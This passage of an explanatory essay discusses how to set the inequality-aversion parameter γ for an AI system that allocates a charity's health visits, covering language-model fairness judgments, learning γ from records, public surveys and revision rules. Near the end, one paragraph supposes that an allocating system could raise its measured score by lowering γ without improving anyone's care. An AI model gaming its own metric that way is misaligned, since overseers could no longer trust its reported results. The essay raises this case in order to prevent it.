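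More capable models do not necessarily judge fairness more as people do. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, asked models the same questions that 150 people had answered about whether their own share of some treasure was acceptable. The small model Phi-4 agreed with people 67 per cent of the time, and the much newer GPT-5.6-Terra 61 per cent. The models applied stricter standards of fairness than people, but almost never gave up anything of their own to help somebody else. A model that disagrees with people may still be right, but its value for inequality aversion then needs some other justification, which is difficult to give for a value that changes with the prompt.

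A language model may still be useful for estimating what each visit would achieve. A separate formula with a fixed γ can then allocate the visits, so that changing a prompt does not change the priority given to the villages. People choosing γ should also be careful about consulting a chatbot first, because *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier research that contact with language models measurably changes how people distribute resources.

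### Learning from past decisions

An organisation that has allocated visits for years has in a sense already chosen a value, and a computer may be able to infer it from those decisions. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) works out when this is possible. Each past choice between two options shows whether the decision-maker's γ is above or below a switch point, so further choices can narrow the range. For example, an official who chose B over both A and C among the three income policies compared earlier must have a γ between 0.72 and 2.2.

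Pardeshi and colleagues prove that a manageable number of past comparisons is enough to predict the decision-maker's other choices almost as well as any power mean could. If everyone's interests count equally, the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected, so going from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles it. If the computer must also learn how much each person counted, the number required grows slightly faster than the number of people. The guarantee requires about four times as many comparisons when a random quarter of the recorded choices are wrong, and about 25 times as many when 40 per cent are wrong.

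The guarantee covers how well the learned p predicts choices, so it does not ensure that the learned p is close to the true one. Two values of p on the same side of every switch point in the data predict the same choices there, but may predict different choices in a new case. In Pardeshi and colleagues' simulations with noisy comparisons, the learned p varied considerably, perhaps because changes in p affect choices less when p is negative (γ above 1).

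The researchers tested the method on a food-donation scheme, using estimates of how 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipients valued the possible destinations. They simulated the decisions from a p they had picked, so the test shows that the method can recover a known answer, but it doesn't show what the scheme's managers cared about. In one simulation p was 2.72, which corresponds to a γ of −1.72 and gives extra weight to people who are already better off. A computer that searches every p could learn a value like this from a biased organisation's records, and the designers would have to decide whether to allow such values.

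This approach is attractive mainly because past decisions reflect real budgets and consequences. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest using it to understand a decision-maker's idea of fairness, and perhaps to imitate a successful decision-maker elsewhere. They accept that imitation raises ethical questions if the model of the decision-maker is wrong.

An estimate of γ from past decisions can be wrong if it rests on a mistaken assumption about what the decision-maker believed. Suppose the charity's manager had a γ of 0.9 but thought that visits could raise the villages' completion rate by only 5 points, when the true figure was 10. The manager would have sent every health worker to the town, because under that belief the villages get visits only if γ is above 1. A computer that uses the true figure to interpret the same records will estimate that γ was 0.5 or less, treating the manager's factual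 error as a value judgement. It will then keep all the visits in the town, although the manager would have sent most of them to the villages after learning the true figure.

Favouritism causes a similar problem. If managers neglected the villages because the people there belonged to another ethnic group, a system that learns individual weights will give those people lower weights. A system that must weight everyone equally will instead infer a low γ from the same neglect, and may then neglect badly-off people in every group.

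A learned value is therefore more useful for checking an organisation than for instructing the AI system that takes over its decisions. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) estimates the welfare function that fits a programme's actual allocations so that people can compare it with the programme's stated aims. If the charity says it puts the worst off first but its records imply a γ below 0.5, its trustees should find out why before anyone automates the pattern.

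### Developers and officials

Developers usually understand best what a value of γ will do inside the system. They can also ask which principles the welfare function should satisfy, instead of asking directly what γ should be. *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) shows how several principles narrow the range of possible values.

| Principle | γ |
|---|---|
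| A gain to any group counts, even while another group is at zero | below 1 |
| Total welfare falls to zero as any group's level approaches zero | 1 or more |
| Total welfare stays below some limit, however much one group gains | above 1 |

The first principle prevents a group that nobody can help from making everyone else's gains worthless. The second prevents the system from driving one group to zero for the sake of another. Both sound reasonable, but every γ violates one of them. Cousins accepts that mathematics alone can't settle which idea of fairness is right, because people's values differ. The developer can use their expertise to explain what the charity gives up with each choice, but their opinion about which loss is worse has no special authority.

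Developers also have their own interests. Cousins finds that the amount of data needed to guarantee a near-optimal result can grow exponentially as γ approaches 1. A developer might therefore prefer a γ of 0.5, which in the example would leave the villages with no visits.

Alternatively, officials or legislators could set the number. They answer to voters or to a court, and they already make similar trade-offs in budgets. Stating γ openly makes it easier to hold them to account, because a councillor from the villages can calculate what a different value would change. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when an AI tool should ask its user for more information, makes this easy by including γ as an explicit setting, so that the tool can follow different ethical or policy priorities.

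Accountability doesn't guarantee a good or stable choice. A new administration may discard the value, as happened with the American weights in 2025. Officials can also choose the value that produces the result they want. A minister whose voters live in the town could favour them by proposing γ = 0.5, which sounds like a moderate concern for the badly off but gives the villages nothing.

Officials can avoid arguing about an exponent by choosing from a portfolio of policies. For the Indian health calls, Kim and colleagues present a portfolio of three and chart what each achieves for women of different ages and levels of education. Programme staff can discuss that chart without knowing what a power mean is. But the chart also makes favouritism easier, because it shows who gains under each policy. As a safeguard, the chart could label the groups only by how well off they are until the officials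 have agreed on a range for γ. The officials could then see the groups' names and choose among the policies that are best within that range.

A legislature or a board of trustees could set the range of permitted values and publish its reasons, managers could choose a value within that range, and developers could report the consequences. For a small charity, trustees are a more realistic choice than a legislature, but they should not also run the system each week.

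### Asking the public

Officials may know little about what the people they serve think, and they can use a survey to find out. Layard and Oparina regard the shape of the social welfare function as an ethical question with no scientific answer, and they use the median response because they think the median voter's view should be decisive. Their value of 0.48 would be the obvious candidate for a British system that maximises life satisfaction. The charity's system uses completion rates instead, so it would need a survey about visits and check-ups.

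A system can also learn from votes. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind had people play an investment game in which some players started with more money than others. The players voted on rules for sharing the proceeds, and the researchers trained an AI system to design a rule that would win such votes. Its rule won more votes than several standard ones, including equal sharing. It partly made up for the players' unequal starting points and gave little to those who contributed little. Nobody had to state a γ, but training a rule to win votes does not reward protecting a group too small to affect the result.

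In a 2023 study by DeepMind researchers, about 2,500 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that could help either whoever would add most to the group's total or the worst-off member. Participants who did not yet know their own position chose to help the worst off more often than those who did, and were more likely to keep to their choice after learning where they stood. Because the experiments offered only two principles, they show the direction of people's preferences but can't be used to set a value for the inequality-aversion parameter.

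*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that in studies of kidney allocation, people's answers differed from one another and changed over time. An organisation that surveys people once may therefore record answers they would not give a month later. Training a model on the answers doesn't solve this. When Han and colleagues trained two models on human fairness judgments, the models moved towards the most common answer instead of reflecting the spread of opinion.

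Participants can also shape the objective directly. In 2024, Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, proposed that people report how much they mind inequality as well as what they want for themselves. The system then maximises the sum of

own benefit − a × (average amount by which others are ahead) − b × (average amount by which others are behind)

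where each person supplies their own a and b. In the charity's case, treat the town and the villages as two participants. The gap between their completion rates is 60 points if all the visits go to the town and 30 if they all go to the villages. The sums are then 100 − 60k and 90 − 30k, where k is the villages' a plus the town's b. The villages get the visits if k is above one third. If the villages report an a of 0.3 and the town a b of 0.1, that is enough.

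This method replaces γ with the participants' own attitudes, and Shirali and colleagues prove that it can't reduce the ordinary total by much. The largest possible proportional loss rises in line with the strength of people's aversion to inequality and does not depend on how many people take part. However, one person can lose much more, and in the worst case that loss grows in proportion to the number of participants, so the charity would need a minimum level of service that applies whatever the calculation recommends.

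The method also gives more influence to people who report strong feelings, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Women in the villages who have become used to poor care may report that the gap hardly bothers them, and the system would then leave them with less. A priority-weighted total avoids this second problem because it depends on how badly off people are, whether or not they complain.

### When people disagree

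Suppose a survey for the charity finds that 60 per cent of people have a γ of 0.4 and 40 per cent have 1.2, and that most of the second group live in the villages. The result depends on how the charity combines the answers.

| Method | Share of visits to the villages |
|---|---|
| Use the median γ (0.4) | 0% |
| Use the mean γ (0.72) | 60% |
| Average the weights that people would put on the villages | 72% |
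| Let each side allocate visits in proportion to its numbers | 40% |
| Act only where both sides agree | no decision |

A few people with extreme views can't move the median much. By contrast, if one person in a hundred answers 50 instead of 0.5, the mean rises by about half a point, which is enough to move the charity from one end of its options to the other. But when opinion falls into two camps, the median reflects only the larger camp's views. Majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose on one issue can expect to win on others. Here the minority are mostly the people who would lose visits, and they would lose them every week.

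Averaging gives the minority some influence, but how much depends on whether the charity averages γ or the weights. Dividing the visits in proportion to support is simpler to explain, but it means there is no single standard for everyone, and it would not work for a decision that can't be split, such as where to build a clinic.

Requiring agreement is more useful when views are closer. If everyone's γ lay between 0.6 and 0.9, they would all send at least 32 per cent of the visits to the villages and at least 12 per cent to the town. The system could allocate those visits straight away and leave the other 56 per cent to the trustees. In the table's example, the two sides don't agree on where to send any of the visits, so none would take place until they did. Some fallback is therefore necessary, and whoever chooses it has considerable power over the outcome.

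Another proposal is to give more say to the people affected. Pregnant women in the villages know what a visit is worth to them, and taxpayers elsewhere lose little if the charity gets γ wrong. But both groups of women are affected here, and each has an interest in the answer. Giving the worse-off group's votes more weight would be circular, because choosing that weight is almost the same question as choosing γ.

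The people affected have a stronger claim to decide other inputs. They can say whether completing the check-ups is the right thing to measure, what makes a visit useful and which level of care is so poor that it should count as zero. These choices can affect who gets visits as much as γ does, and the women know more about them than a national sample would. A fair arrangement might let the women decide these inputs and give them a right to challenge the results, while a wider public sets γ, with every person's answer counting equally. If that public is as divided as in the example, the allocation should not depend on the median answer alone. Guaranteeing each group a share of visits would protect the minority whichever value of γ is chosen.

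### Who may revise the number, and when

The system should not be able to change γ. For any unequal outcome, the equally distributed equivalent rises as γ falls. With completion rates of 80 and 20 per cent, it is 40 per cent at γ = 1 and 50 per cent at γ = 0. A system rewarded on this figure could therefore raise its score by lowering γ, without any woman getting more care. For the same reason, the managers whose performance the figure measures should not control γ, and comparisons with earlier years should use the same γ for every year.

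Staff can correct data and forecasts whenever they find errors. Changes to γ should be left to the body that set it, which should review the value at fixed intervals and after events that undermine the original choice, such as a new way of measuring health or the addition of a much poorer district. Before voting on a change, the body should see who would gain and lose. Raising γ from 0.4 to 0.5 would change nothing in the example, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 would transfer about two thirds of the visits to the villages. The charity could phase in a change of that size so that women in the town don't lose their health worker halfway through a pregnancy.

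Emergencies need a rule written in advance, because people disagree about whether priority for the worst off should strengthen or weaken when conditions deteriorate. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) analyses welfare functions in which this priority changes with the overall level of welfare. In one version, it weakens in bad times, as in intensive care units that switch to crisis rules when they run short of resources. In the opposite version, the most vulnerable get more priority in bad times. An Atkinson total with a fixed γ keeps the same priority in good and bad times, since halving everyone's level leaves its ranking unchanged.

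If the charity wants a different γ during an epidemic, its trustees should decide beforehand what the emergency value is, who can declare an emergency and when the declaration expires. Otherwise the person running the system that week will make the choice under pressure, and the emergency value may stay in place long after the epidemic ends.
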